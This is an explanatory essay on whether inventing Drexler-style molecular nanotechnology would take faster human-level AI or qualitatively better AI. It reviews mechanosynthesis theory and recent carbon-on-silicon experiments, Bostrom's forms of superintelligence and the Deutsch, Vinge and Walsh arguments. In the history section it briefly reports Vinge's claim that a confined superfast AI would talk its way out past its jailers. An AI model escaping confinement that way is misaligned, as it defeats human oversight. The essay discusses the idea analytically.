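# Would an AI Need a New Kind of Intelligence to Invent Nanotechnology?

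## What do "nanotechnology-level invention" and "qualitative shift" mean?

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology in which programmable molecular machines would build products with atomic precision, including more of these machines. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s. Nobody has built it. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy interviewed five people who know the subject and found no scientific consensus that anyone could.

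Writers on artificial intelligence use molecular nanotechnology as a standard example of what a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's, might invent. People might eventually invent it with the kind of thinking they already do, in which case an AI would only have to do that thinking faster or in greater quantity. Or it might require thinking that people cannot do at all. Both possibilities are vague until we know what the invention involves and what would count as a different kind of thinking.

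### The technology and the word

The word "nanotechnology" covers much more than Drexler's proposal. *The History of Nanoscience and Nanotechnology* traces the idea to a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, who described using machines to build smaller machines, down to the molecular level. The Japanese scientist Norio Taniguchi coined the word in 1974 for processing materials by one atom or one molecule. It now also covers nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes, whose useful structure measures some nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. These are the products on sale today, which manufacturers make in bulk by conventional processing. Nobody can program nanotubes to build anything. Drexler, in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, complains that the term "got hijacked" to fund this sort of research.

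Atomically precise manufacturing, the manufacturing side of molecular nanotechnology, means making things in which every atom has a specified place. Open Philanthropy separates the two terms more sharply, using "molecular nanotechnology" for the tiny mobile "assemblers" of Drexler's early writing and "atomically precise manufacturing" for a later, more detailed proposal in which very small machine parts work together to make large objects. The broader usage is common in discussions of AI, and the difference matters little to whether an AI would need a new kind of intelligence.

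The central chemical step is mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by mechanically guiding reactive molecules to chosen positions. In ordinary chemistry, molecules tumble about in a liquid and react when they happen to meet. Drexler, in *Engines Of Creation* (1986), compares the self-assembly of a virus to putting car parts in a large box, shaking it, and finding a finished car inside. Some viruses do form this way, because each protein sticks only where its bumps and hollows fit. Mechanosynthesis is more like a car factory, where a robot arm holds the door against the frame for welding. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* similarly describes Drexler's assembler as a device like an industrial robot that holds reactive groups of atoms and so controls when and where they react.

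The comparison can mislead in one respect, because the machine would hold whole reactive molecules, not loose atoms. Critics long pictured tiny fingers picking up atoms, a picture Drexler rejects. The machine would restrict the molecules' motion to about a tenth of a nanometre, so that ordinary chemistry forms the bond in the intended place. The ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins by following instructions on a strand of RNA, is a natural relative of such a machine.

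### A design on paper and a device that works

Much of Drexler's work is exploratory engineering, which means using known physics to work out what a device could do if it were built, before anyone can build it. This needs very little new science. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes the field, even says that people could have "conceived and analyzed—though not built" molecular nanotechnology with the scientific knowledge of forty years earlier.

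Building it also requires finding a route from present tools to a first crude machine, making that machine, discovering why it fails, and correcting the theory. According to Open Philanthropy, a US National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed Drexler's calculations and identified no specific technical flaw in them. Yet the committee would not rely on them to predict what real manufacturing systems could achieve, and it recommended funding experimental demonstrations. The experimental record is still thin compared with the theory. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* reports impressive chemistry from molecular machines but describes their catalysis as "practically still at the proof of concept stage".

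A nanotechnology-level invention means developing a technology as far beyond present practice as molecular nanotechnology, from theory to a working device. An AI that wrote another book like *Nanosystems*, Drexler's technical book of 1992, would not meet this definition, because it would have produced only theory, which a human has already done. The definition specifies how large the advance must be, but not which technology it must produce. This matters because molecular nanotechnology may turn out to be impossible. In that case no intelligence could invent it, but one could still ask what sort of mind it would take to invent something equally far beyond present practice.

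### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished three ways in which a mind could exceed ours.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a particular brain in software. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a brain writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At that rate, a four-hour afternoon contains 40,000 hours of thought, or about twenty years of full-time work. At a million times human speed, a working day would hold roughly a millennium of intellectual labour. Physical events would still happen at their usual speed, so to the slower of these two emulations a falling teacup would seem to take hours to reach the carpet, and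 an overnight chemical test would seem to take years.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, notes that it does best at tasks that its members can split up and do in parallel. Ten times as many people looking for one fact on the internet will find it only a little sooner, whereas one person thinking ten times faster would find it in about a tenth of the time. Companies and scientific communities are modest collective intelligences. A superintelligent one would have to outperform every existing one by a wide margin across many general fields.

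*Quality superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo, defines a quality superintelligence as at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". This definition is nearly circular. The reading-group guide gives a firmer one, that a quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. Bostrom compares the difference to the gap between humans and other animals, and to the gap between people who have a certain mental ability and people who lack it. The guide also illustrates the three forms of superintelligence with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

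Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly (their "direct reach") but have the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time build the others. For example, a very fast mind of ordinary quality might spend its first subjective centuries designing a better mind, which would then invent the nanotechnology. Whether an AI "needs" better thinking for such an invention may therefore depend on whether the question is about the AI that starts this process or the one that completes the invention.

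### Narrow speedup, general speedup, qualitative shift

Bostrom's forms describe minds, but ranking the help an AI gives to research is more useful for the question of invention. This ranking includes a distinction that his scheme does not make.

In a narrow speedup, AI makes particular steps of research faster while people do the rest. Protein design is the clearest example. For decades chemists could not reliably work out which chain of amino acids would fold into a shape they wanted. Drexler credits AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, and later generative models with removing that obstacle. People still choose the goal, make the protein and test it. A narrow speedup can be very large. The Foresight Institute hopes for machines that design products thousands of times faster than teams of engineers, and says that this would not require "the full range of human cognition".

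A general speedup is human-level thinking on every task, run faster or in more copies. Bostrom's emulation is one example, and a million copies of it working on one project would be another. The term covers both his speed and collective forms of superintelligence.

A qualitative shift is a gain in intelligence that lets a mind solve problems that no practical amount of human-level thinking would solve. The usual example is our own species. Chimpanzees use simple tools, but hardly anyone thinks that faster chimpanzees, or more of them, would have invented a steam engine.

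The phrase "just a speedup" for science could describe AlphaFold or a million tireless researchers who each think ten thousand times faster than we do. Suppose a project takes ten years: two years of protein design, five years of other thinking, and three years of waiting for experiments. An AI that makes protein design a thousand times faster shortens the project to about eight years. An AI that does all the thinking a thousand times faster compresses seven years into two and a half days, and the project takes a little over three years. Those three years are the experimental bottleneck, the time a project spends waiting for the physical world, which faster thinking does not shorten. In general, if a share *p* of the work runs *s* times faster, the new duration is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of the old one, so it cannot fall below 1 − *p* however large *s* becomes. Someone who has only tools like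 AlphaFold in mind will find talk of AI inventing nanotechnology absurd, and may not notice that an opponent means something else by "speedup".

A qualitative shift does not fit into this arithmetic, because the formula assumes a project that people would finish sooner or later. That assumption is hard to test because the result depends on how much time people are given. With unlimited time, they would finish almost any project. For example, there are 20 kinds of amino acid, so a protein 100 amino acids long could be any of 20^100 chains, or about 10^130. A chemist with unlimited time and materials could make and test every one, and would eventually find the best protein of that length for any purpose without understanding why it worked. By that standard, even the best possible protein designer would only be faster than this chemist. Allowing too little time distorts the comparison in the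 other direction. In one afternoon, an expert can solve problems that a beginner cannot solve at all in that time, and nobody takes this as evidence that they have different kinds of mind.

So "qualitative" has to be relative to a budget of at least time, people and experiments. Let *H*(*T*, *N*, *E*) be the chance that *N* human-level minds, organised as well as possible, solve a given problem with *T* years of thinking each and *E* experiments. Let *A*(*T*, *N*, *E*) be the chance that *N* of the new minds solve it with the same budget. The new minds show a qualitative shift, for that problem and that budget, if *H* is close to zero and *A* is not. With a larger budget *H* may rise, and the same difference between the minds will then count as one of speed or efficiency.

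The right budget depends on how much thinking an AI could do. A million copies of a human-level researcher, each running ten thousand times faster than a brain, would do ten billion researcher-years of thinking in one calendar year. Anyone who says that nanotechnology-level invention needs a qualitative shift is saying that even this would not be enough, which is a far stronger claim than that human scientists will not manage it this century.

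A general speedup raises *T* and *N* enormously but *E* much less, because those ten billion years of thought come with only one calendar year of laboratory work. More laboratories can run side by side, but they help little when each test depends on the result of the last. How the definition classifies a mind can therefore depend on how scarce experiments are. A mind that learns from ten experiments what human-level minds learn from ten thousand would look merely more efficient where experiments are cheap and quick, but would solve problems that the others could not where experiments are scarce.

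### How the question arose

Drexler's first paper on the subject, *Molecular Engineering* (1981), proposed that the ability to design proteins would open a path to machinery "able to position reactive groups to atomic precision". *Engines Of Creation* brought the idea to general readers five years later. In its foreword, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky already connected nanotechnology with AI, but he expected people to assemble molecular parts into intelligent machines, whereas today's discussion is about AI inventing nanotechnology.

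The distinction between faster and better minds came from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers would eventually talk its way out. Vinge called such fast thinking "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind running faster. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He remarked that most speculation about superintelligence seemed to rest on the weak model.

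Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, kept the vocabulary. "Weak superintelligence" was an intellect with about the same abilities as a human brain but much faster, and Bostrom expected it to follow from a few doublings of processor speed once AI had reached human level. A 2005 postscript added strong superintelligence, which was "functionally superior" as well as faster. Bostrom still treated molecular nanotechnology there as a means to AI, since mature nanotechnology might allow a brain to be scanned and copied. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that shares its title with the later book, instead treated nanotechnology as a product of superintelligence, listing advanced molecular manufacturing first among the technologies that a superintelligence could develop quickly. The essay also suggested that better architectures and learning algorithms, though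 harder to predict, might matter more than processing power. The 2014 book then replaced the weak and strong categories with the three forms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used nanotechnology as a measure of what AI could do, and he returned to the example in his later arguments about catastrophe. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed that a sufficiently powerful intelligence might need only a short time, as humans measure it, to achieve nanotechnology. A mind could be "sufficiently powerful" in this sense by thinking faster than people or by thinking better.

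## What would have to be worked out to build molecular nanotechnology?

Drexler's *Nanosystems* is still the fullest technical account of molecular nanotechnology. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the book's opening figures. Machines would position reactive molecules to about 0.1 nanometres, less than the length of a carbon-carbon bond. Each device would carry out more than a million operations per second. A system of these devices would assemble a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds (just under three hours), and a production system could double its own equipment in the same time. At that rate, one factory would become several hundred within a day.

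These figures are calculations. Microscopes can already position molecules as finely as the first figure requires, but nobody has built a system that could test the rest. Rintamaki, who checked part of the book, judged that its mathematics "seems to work enough to be interesting", even if real machines turned out slower or weaker than calculated.

A reliable chemical step would be only a beginning, because a kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. One device placing a million atoms per second would need 1.6 trillion years to assemble them, over a hundred times the age of the universe. Finishing in 10,000 seconds would take about 5 × 10^15 devices working at once. Nobody could make that many one at a time, so the proposal depends on machines that build more machines.

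### Two routes to stiff machines

Everything at this scale shakes with heat, and a machine that shakes too much puts atoms in the wrong place. At temperature *T*, a part held with stiffness *s* moves by a typical distance of √(*kT*/*s*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre moves about 0.02 nanometres, which is small enough for placing atoms. A part a hundred times softer moves about 0.2 nanometres, more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond. This is why most designs use diamond or something like it, and why experimenters work at very low temperatures.

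One route, proposed in Drexler's 1981 paper, starts with proteins, which are soft. Engineers would design proteins that assemble themselves in water into simple machines. Those machines would join other molecules into stiffer machines, and after several generations the machines would be stiff enough to build with diamond-like materials. The main attraction of this route is that cells make proteins by the billion. AI has also made proteins much easier to design.

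The middle of this route is the difficult part. Protein machines work in water, but the reactive tools for building diamond would react with the water. It is also unclear why a soft protein would hold such a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does. Chemists have built some impressive soft machines, including a British team's molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule and sets it down elsewhere as the acidity of the solution changes. But the arm works on complex organic molecules, and no one has used a machine of this kind to make a stiffer one.

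The other route starts from scanning-probe microscopes, which move a fine tip across a surface at a distance of less than a nanometre. The tip can sense single atoms and push them around. In 1990 Don Eigler's group at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on nickel cooled to 4 degrees Celsius above absolute zero. These instruments can work directly on hard materials in a vacuum, but they are large and slow, and handle one site at a time. Rintamaki regards stiff machines in a vacuum as the final form of the technology, and thinks protein machines might help in getting there.

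### Five stages

Rintamaki divides the development into five stages, from a single guided reaction to an object large enough to hold.

| Stage | What it would take | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided reaction | Making or breaking a chosen bond by mechanical positioning | Reached on silicon, not on diamond |
| Three-dimensional structure | Many such reactions in sequence, building away from the surface | Begun, with carbon chains four atoms long |
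| Motor | A moving, electrically driven part made by mechanosynthesis | Not reached |
| Assembler | A programmable machine that makes parts for other machines | Not reached |
| Large product | Vast numbers of machines working together | Not reached |

The xenon letters barely count as an example of the first stage, because xenon atoms stick only weakly to the metal and form no ordinary chemical bonds with it. A better example came in 2003, when a Japanese team used a microscope tip to pull single silicon atoms out of a silicon surface and put them back by mechanical contact alone. Rintamaki considers their paper one of the most important in the field's history.

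Reaching one stage does not guarantee reaching the next. Chemists already make molecular motors by ordinary synthesis, but these perform far worse than the motors described in *Nanosystems*, and even a better motor would not be an assembler. Ventura (2026) points out in *Engines of Creation at 40* that an assembler need not be able to make everything or copy itself. A useful factory could consist of many specialised machines, although it would still need power, prepared raw materials, and ways to deal with waste and errors.

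### Placing two carbon atoms on diamond

The step theorists have studied most closely is placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A machine that repeated this step might build diamond of any shape. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who took up Drexler's programme, designed a tool to do this, a small diamond-like cage that carries the carbon pair on two germanium atoms. Germanium holds carbon less tightly than another carbon atom would.

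A tool this small can hold its cargo only by chemical bonds, so to deliver the cargo it must bond it to the surface and then break its own bonds to it. In 2004 David Mann, Jingping Peng, Freitas and Merkle published a simulation of the whole sequence. When the tool comes down, the pair bonds to the diamond while still attached to the tool. This happens readily because it lowers the energy by about 3 electronvolts (breaking one strong chemical bond takes several). Pulling the tool away and leaving the pair behind then takes about 5 electronvolts. The microscope can supply that much by pulling, but it cannot control which bonds break, and pulling the pair back off the diamond, which undoes the placement, takes less energy.

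In simulations, the germanium tool failed four times out of five, and a version with silicon in place of germanium failed every time. Even one success in five is surprisingly high. The team put the extra barrier to success at about 1 electronvolt, which would allow roughly one success in 10^17 attempts if heat alone decided between the two outcomes at room temperature. They attributed the successes to the much larger energy of the model's moving atoms, about 17 electronvolts. A computational physicist who reviewed the work in 2023 wanted a better account of where that figure came from.

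Freitas's patent on making the tool, *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, treats the 20 per cent success rate as encouraging and suggests that other tools or colder conditions might raise it. But the simulation also showed that two of these tools would fuse if they met tip to tip, and that a tool touching another's side would tear off hydrogen atoms and spoil itself. A microscope with a single tool could avoid both accidents, but a factory would have to keep enormous numbers of tools apart.

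Two years later the group reported a much better result in *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*. They recalculated the quantum-mechanical forces step by step as the atoms moved, and the germanium tool now placed the pair at temperatures up to 300 K, about room temperature. The silicon tool worked at 80 K but was not controllable at 300 K, and a tin tool was distorted after use. The germanium tool could also place a second pair one space away from the first and fit a third between them. An error of more than 0.03 nanometres along one direction would spoil this last step, a tighter limit than the 0.1 nanometres in *Nanosystems*.

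The reviewing physicist doubted that atoms would end up in the higher-energy state every time. That doubt is reasonable but not decisive, because the atoms' vibrations, which a simple comparison of energies leaves out, also affect which state is more likely. The two simulations gave different results for a single chemical step, and only an experiment could show which was right.

### Why the diamond experiments stopped

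Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had been asking for such an experiment for years. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes him complaining at a 2005 debate that nobody had done even the most basic step, pulling one hydrogen atom off a diamond surface. Moriarty was sceptical of Drexler's machines, but he approved of how Freitas and his colleagues were doing their research and agreed to test it.

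Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis for atomically precise nanotechnology to be explored experimentally* reports that the British government awarded a five-year grant of £1.53 million in 2008, a good sum for this field. The theory was also ready. *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* described nine tools that could together build diamond, and worked through 65 reaction sequences, including those for making and recharging the tools.

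Moriarty's group gave up on diamond after ten months because they could not reliably see the surface. An experimenter who tries to place two carbon atoms can learn from the result only by checking whether they landed in the right place, which requires images that show the individual atoms before and after. Only one group had managed to take such an image of the diamond surface in question.

So a seemingly simpler problem stopped the experiment before it could test which bonds would break. The theorists had carefully calculated energies and side reactions, but their calculations did not address this problem. The group moved to silicon, whose surface is much easier to image. Foresight Institute's *Mechanical manipulation of silicon dimers on a silicon surface (video)* describes how they used a microscope tip to flip pairs of silicon atoms mechanically from one position to another. This was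 a mechanical switch, but it added no atoms to the surface.

### Carbon on silicon, 2025–2026

The next results came from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. It was previously Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a page on Somewhereville, the blog of one of the company's scientists. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors on its papers. For years the staff filed patents instead of publishing. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) announced their first experimental paper, which dealt with tool molecules standing on a silicon surface.

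The main innovation in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) is a scanning tunnelling microscope in which the tip and the workpiece swap places. In an ordinary one, a sharp tip moves over the surface and the instrument measures the tiny current across the gap. Usually nobody knows exactly how the last few atoms of the tip are arranged, which is a serious handicap if those atoms are supposed to take part in a reaction. In the inverted microscope, the workpiece is the flat silicon end of the moving probe, tens of nanometres across. Tall, identical molecules stand on the surface below, and each one acts both as the sharp tip that images the workpiece and as a tool that reacts with it. When a tool is spent, the operators move the workpiece to a fresh one.

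In their first demonstration, a tool molecule pulled a chosen hydrogen atom off the silicon in 27 of 28 trials. No current flowed during the reaction, so the mechanical approach caused it.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) then added atoms. They removed two hydrogen atoms from hydrogen-covered silicon to leave a pair of reactive sites. The tool was a cage molecule with three legs, a germanium atom at the top, and a pair of carbon atoms attached to the germanium under a protective cap of iodine. The team used a voltage to remove the iodine and lined up the exposed carbon with the reactive sites. They then set the voltage to zero and brought the two sides together repeatedly, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time and taking an image between attempts, until the image changed. When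 they drew back, the bond to the germanium broke and the carbon pair stayed on the silicon.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The team placed a second pair beside the first in 71 of 73 attempts. They also placed a new pair on top of an existing one to make a chain of four carbon atoms, which worked in 45 of 49 attempts for the first chain and 27 of 32 for a second chain next to it. In another sequence they laid down nine pairs in the shape of an X. They did all of this at 4 K. Posch (2026), in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, reasonably called the work a step closer to molecular assemblers but not yet the leap to them.

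The results also bear on the disagreement between the simulations of diamond. The team calculated that carbon bonds slightly more strongly to the tool's germanium than to the workpiece (5.20 against 5.14 electronvolts). On those figures alone, the carbon should tend to stay with the tool, but it nearly always stayed on the workpiece. This weakens the argument that placement cannot be reliable when a simple comparison of energies is against it. It does not confirm the 2006 simulation, because the workpiece was silicon rather than diamond and the tool was different.

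The condition of the surface mattered a great deal. When Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on bare silicon, without the protective hydrogen, it left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the workpiece. The team then made a new tool with slightly shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium, so that it would hold its carbon pair more firmly. This tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the less extreme temperature of 77 K. The team used it to carve an L shape by removing about ten atoms in sequence.

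These are the best results the field has had, although they come from a single company that hopes to sell the technology and treats the underlying data as its intellectual property. They are also very far from what an assembler would need. Based on the four success rates in the carbon experiment, the chance of making a pattern of eight carbon atoms without a mistake is about 70 per cent. The assembler arm in *Nanosystems* has about 4 million atoms. If each step added two of them, an even chance of finishing without a mistake would require a failure rate of about one in 3 million. The lowest failure rate in the carbon experiment was about one in 37. Checking each step and repairing mistakes would allow a higher failure rate, and Blue and colleagues made a start by removing a stray silicon atom from the surface.

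### The Drexler–Smalley dispute

The new experiments are also relevant to the best-known argument about whether molecular nanotechnology is possible. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, attacked Drexler's proposal in *Scientific American* in 2001. According to Rintamaki, who believes Drexler won the dispute, Smalley had two objections. The "fat fingers" objection was that controlling a reaction requires controlling about ten atoms around the site, where there isn't room for that many manipulators. The "sticky fingers" objection was that the manipulators would bond to the atoms they carried and not release them.

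Drexler answered that experimenters had already placed single atoms, so sticking could not be a universal obstacle. He added that a machine would not need a separate finger to hold each atom near the reaction. About three atoms at the tip would be enough, and the structure of the molecules would keep the others in place.

The two debated again in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley now accepted that enzymes and ribosomes guide reactions without fingers, but objected that they need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make most of the hard materials Drexler's machines require. Drexler replied that the machines in *Nanosystems* would use no enzymes and no liquid, and he called for research on how to put whole systems together.

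The silicon experiments support Drexler on the narrow question of whether a machine can guide a single reaction. One upright molecule was enough to control the reaction site, and it released its carbon more than nine times in ten. But Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem was real. On bare silicon, the tool often pulled away a silicon atom instead of leaving its carbon behind. The experimenters overcame this by preparing the surface and choosing a suitable tool, and they may have to do so again for every new material. Smalley's point about water is still an unsolved problem for the protein route. Neither man had experiments that could settle the larger question of whether whole factories could work, and no such experiments exist today.

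Because of the dispute, US government money for nanotechnology went almost entirely to the small-scale chemistry that Smalley favoured. Rintamaki thinks the loss of scientific momentum did even more harm, because for years many scientists dismissed Drexler's proposal as pseudoscience.

### The missed timetable and a guess of sixty years

Freitas and Merkle went ahead anyway, and in 2000 they began what became the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose network that had 25 participants in four countries by 2010. The network planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, then assemble complex structures under program control, then run many such processes in parallel, and finally build a desktop factory. It aimed to complete the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial factories by 2030. Its *What is a Nanofactory?* still suggests that molecular manufacturing might produce medical robots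 "perhaps by the 2020s". The network has not published a demonstration of the first step, mechanosynthesis on diamond.

This is weaker evidence that the task is impossible than it looks, because the projection assumed ideal funding, which the group put at $1 million to $5 million a year. The group estimated that the work received money and donated time worth about $200,000 a year until 2007 and about $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010. But Moriarty had a substantial grant, and the diamond experiments did not stop for lack of money.

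The physicist who reviewed the carbon-pair simulation in 2023 also went over this history and concluded that research on diamond mechanosynthesis was "fairly dead". The physicist guessed that molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 years, if it ever came, because nobody had managed to deposit even one pair of carbon atoms on a surface and every later stage would bring its own endless engineering problems. This guess assumed the rate of research at the time and did not cover a large speedup.

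Three years later, one of those reasons no longer holds, because CBN's scientists have deposited carbon pairs hundreds of times, though on silicon. The guess also relied on the published literature, which had almost stopped after 2013. A private company was working on the problem but saying little about it, so the rate of research in 2023 was higher than it seemed. Sixty years may still be about right for people working at an ordinary pace, since the motor, the assembler and the factory all still have to be built, but this is a guess, and nobody has a method for making a much better one.

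### Design, computation or laboratory work?

How much a better or faster mind could help depends on what is holding each stage back, which at present is mostly laboratory work. A guided reaction on diamond needs a dependable way to image the surface. A three-dimensional structure needs longer sequences with far fewer mistakes. Every attempt requires an ultra-high vacuum, extreme cold and a silicon probe cleaned by heating it to 1,200 °C, and works on only one site at a time. Automation should help here. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in the United States, that manipulates individual molecules. But better control of the instrument will not by itself solve the problem of imaging diamond.

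Computing power is the main limit on choosing new tools and reactions, and probably on designing the motor. The 2006 simulation of carbon on a 200-atom diamond surface took more than 100,000 hours of processor time, according to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*. The *Nanosystems* arm has 20,000 times as many atoms as that surface. A motor is harder to model than a static structure of the same size because its parts slide past each other while a current or an electric field drives them.

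The assembler and the large product need design more than anything else. Rintamaki says that even the arm in *Nanosystems* is not well understood, and expects the first assembler to be something smaller that nobody has yet worked out in detail. For the large product, someone must decide how about 10^15 devices would divide the labour, receive materials, get rid of heat and keep working when a few break. The missing middle of the protein route is also a design problem. Much of this is exploratory engineering, which people or machines could do now.

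The sorting is least certain for the stages that nobody has reached. In 2007, placing carbon on diamond looked like a computational problem that theorists had nearly solved. Within two years, Moriarty's group had found that it was a laboratory problem. A motor or an assembler that looks like a design problem today could also change category once someone tries to build it.

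## Could human-level minds do it if they were faster or more numerous?

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, thinks no invention could require a kind of thinking that people lack. In his view, people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any mind could, so an AI might invent molecular nanotechnology before we do, but only because it had more speed, memory or time.

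In the podcast interview *David Deutsch* (2022), Dwarkesh Patel asked for the reasoning. Deutsch began with hardware, arguing that a brain is a general-purpose computer, so with enough time and memory it could run any program that any other computer can run. It is therefore limited only by speed and memory, and people can extend both with machines. Even if other minds had a special organ that we lack, say for mathematical insight, an artificial device could do the same job, because the organ could only exchange signals with the rest of the brain and the device could compute the same signals.

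The rest of the argument is about ideas. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some truths may be beyond us however much hardware we add, as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* argues that this amounts to claiming the world cannot be explained, and so is little better than an appeal to the supernatural. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the world could be explicable to some minds and not to ours. We would have trouble noticing, since nobody can list the ideas that people can't have.

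Patel raised a more practical objection. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a national literacy survey and cannot do things like add up a bank deposit slip, and Patel asked whether all of them could have come up with quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, except for people with brain defects, and that the others are held back by what they have learned and wanted to learn. Patel thought differences in brain hardware were a simpler explanation, since identical twins who grow up in different families still have very similar IQ scores. Patel probably has the better argument, but the dispute matters little here, because an AI project could copy its most capable researcher rather than an average one.

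Deutsch concedes that some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a very long list of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe. So his argument is about what a mind could do with unlimited time, whereas a qualitative shift depends on what a mind can do in limited time. Suppose that some better mind is a program that needs 10^30 arithmetic operations to invent nanotechnology. People could in principle carry out that program by hand, but a million copies of a person, each running ten thousand times faster than a brain and doing one operation per subjective second, would take about three trillion years. They could run the program on a computer instead, but then the better mind would be doing the inventing. If Deutsch is right, human-level minds would eventually succeed, but they might take far too long for it to be of any use.

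Deutsch's argument also applies only to minds that are general in the way ours are, which for him includes choosing what to work on. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that an AI would convince him it was generally intelligent if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. A system that only carries out the steps people assign to it would speed up only those steps, however fast it ran.

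### Building a better mind first

Bostrom argues that the forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, but that each has the indirect reach to build the others in time. Similarly, human-level minds would not have to invent nanotechnology themselves if they could design a mind that would. In that case, a general speedup would lead to nanotechnology even if inventing it required a qualitative shift in intelligence.

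In *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom gives several reasons to think that better minds than ours could be built, including electronic parts about ten million times faster than neurons, better memory, and software that engineers can edit easily. Another is that a digital mind could have dedicated machinery for scientific subjects such as chemistry. People recognise a face at once because the brain has powerful dedicated machinery for vision, but they have to reason slowly about most scientific subjects. With similar machinery for chemistry, a digital mind might see which of two bonds will break as easily as we see which of two cups is closer.

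Walsh (2016), a computer scientist, doubts in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that minds can improve minds so readily. Walsh points out that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's own ability. For example, deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but better speech recognition did nothing to improve deep learning. Each improvement may also be smaller than the last. If the first redesign makes a mind 50 per cent better and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain is 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … per cent, so the mind never becomes more than twice as good as it was at the start, however many times it redesigns itself.

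Whether the gains from using AI to improve AI shrink or grow is partly an empirical question. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, states that they grow only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the performance of AI software, many times over. Estimates from several kinds of software suggest that doubling the effort has usually more than doubled performance, but MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of accelerating progress at only about even. That is high enough to take seriously the possibility that human-level minds could reach nanotechnology indirectly, by building more capable AI, but it leaves open whether they could invent it themselves.

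### The faster dog

Vinge makes the best-known argument that extra speed would not be enough. He imagines a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years without arriving at any human insight. Walsh adapts the argument, saying that a faster dog would still be unlikely to play chess, and quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that processing power is not "pixie dust". Walsh adds that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which extra speed might not replace.

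The usual reply is that people already do science, which dogs have never done at any speed. Deutsch's account of animals helps explain why this difference matters. A wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest needs an extremely sophisticated program to find a new way round every tree. But that program comes from the wolf's genes, and would lead another wolf to do the same thing in the same place. Running it faster would produce the same behaviour sooner. People, by contrast, make up explanations, criticise them and build on the ones that survive, so more time can give them something new. Vinge similarly said that our ability to try out "what if's" in our heads lets us solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does.

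Patel doubted that animals lack creativity entirely. A cat may climb on a counter and jump onto a door handle without ever having seen another cat do it, which looks like forming a theory and testing it. If cats have a little creativity, up to a limit, people might have more and still have a limit. Deutsch replied that the program that lets a cat jump onto a branch could also work on a door handle, but neither of them had a way to settle the point.

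Walsh also rejects the idea that human intelligence is a special threshold, treating it as one point on a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human. Nanotechnology might therefore be as far beyond us as chess is beyond a dog. But this view is hard to reconcile with human history. With much the same brains, people went from stone axes to microscopes that place pairs of carbon atoms on silicon, while dogs have made no comparable progress. The example of the faster dog is therefore good evidence that speed is not enough for every mind, but poor evidence about human minds.

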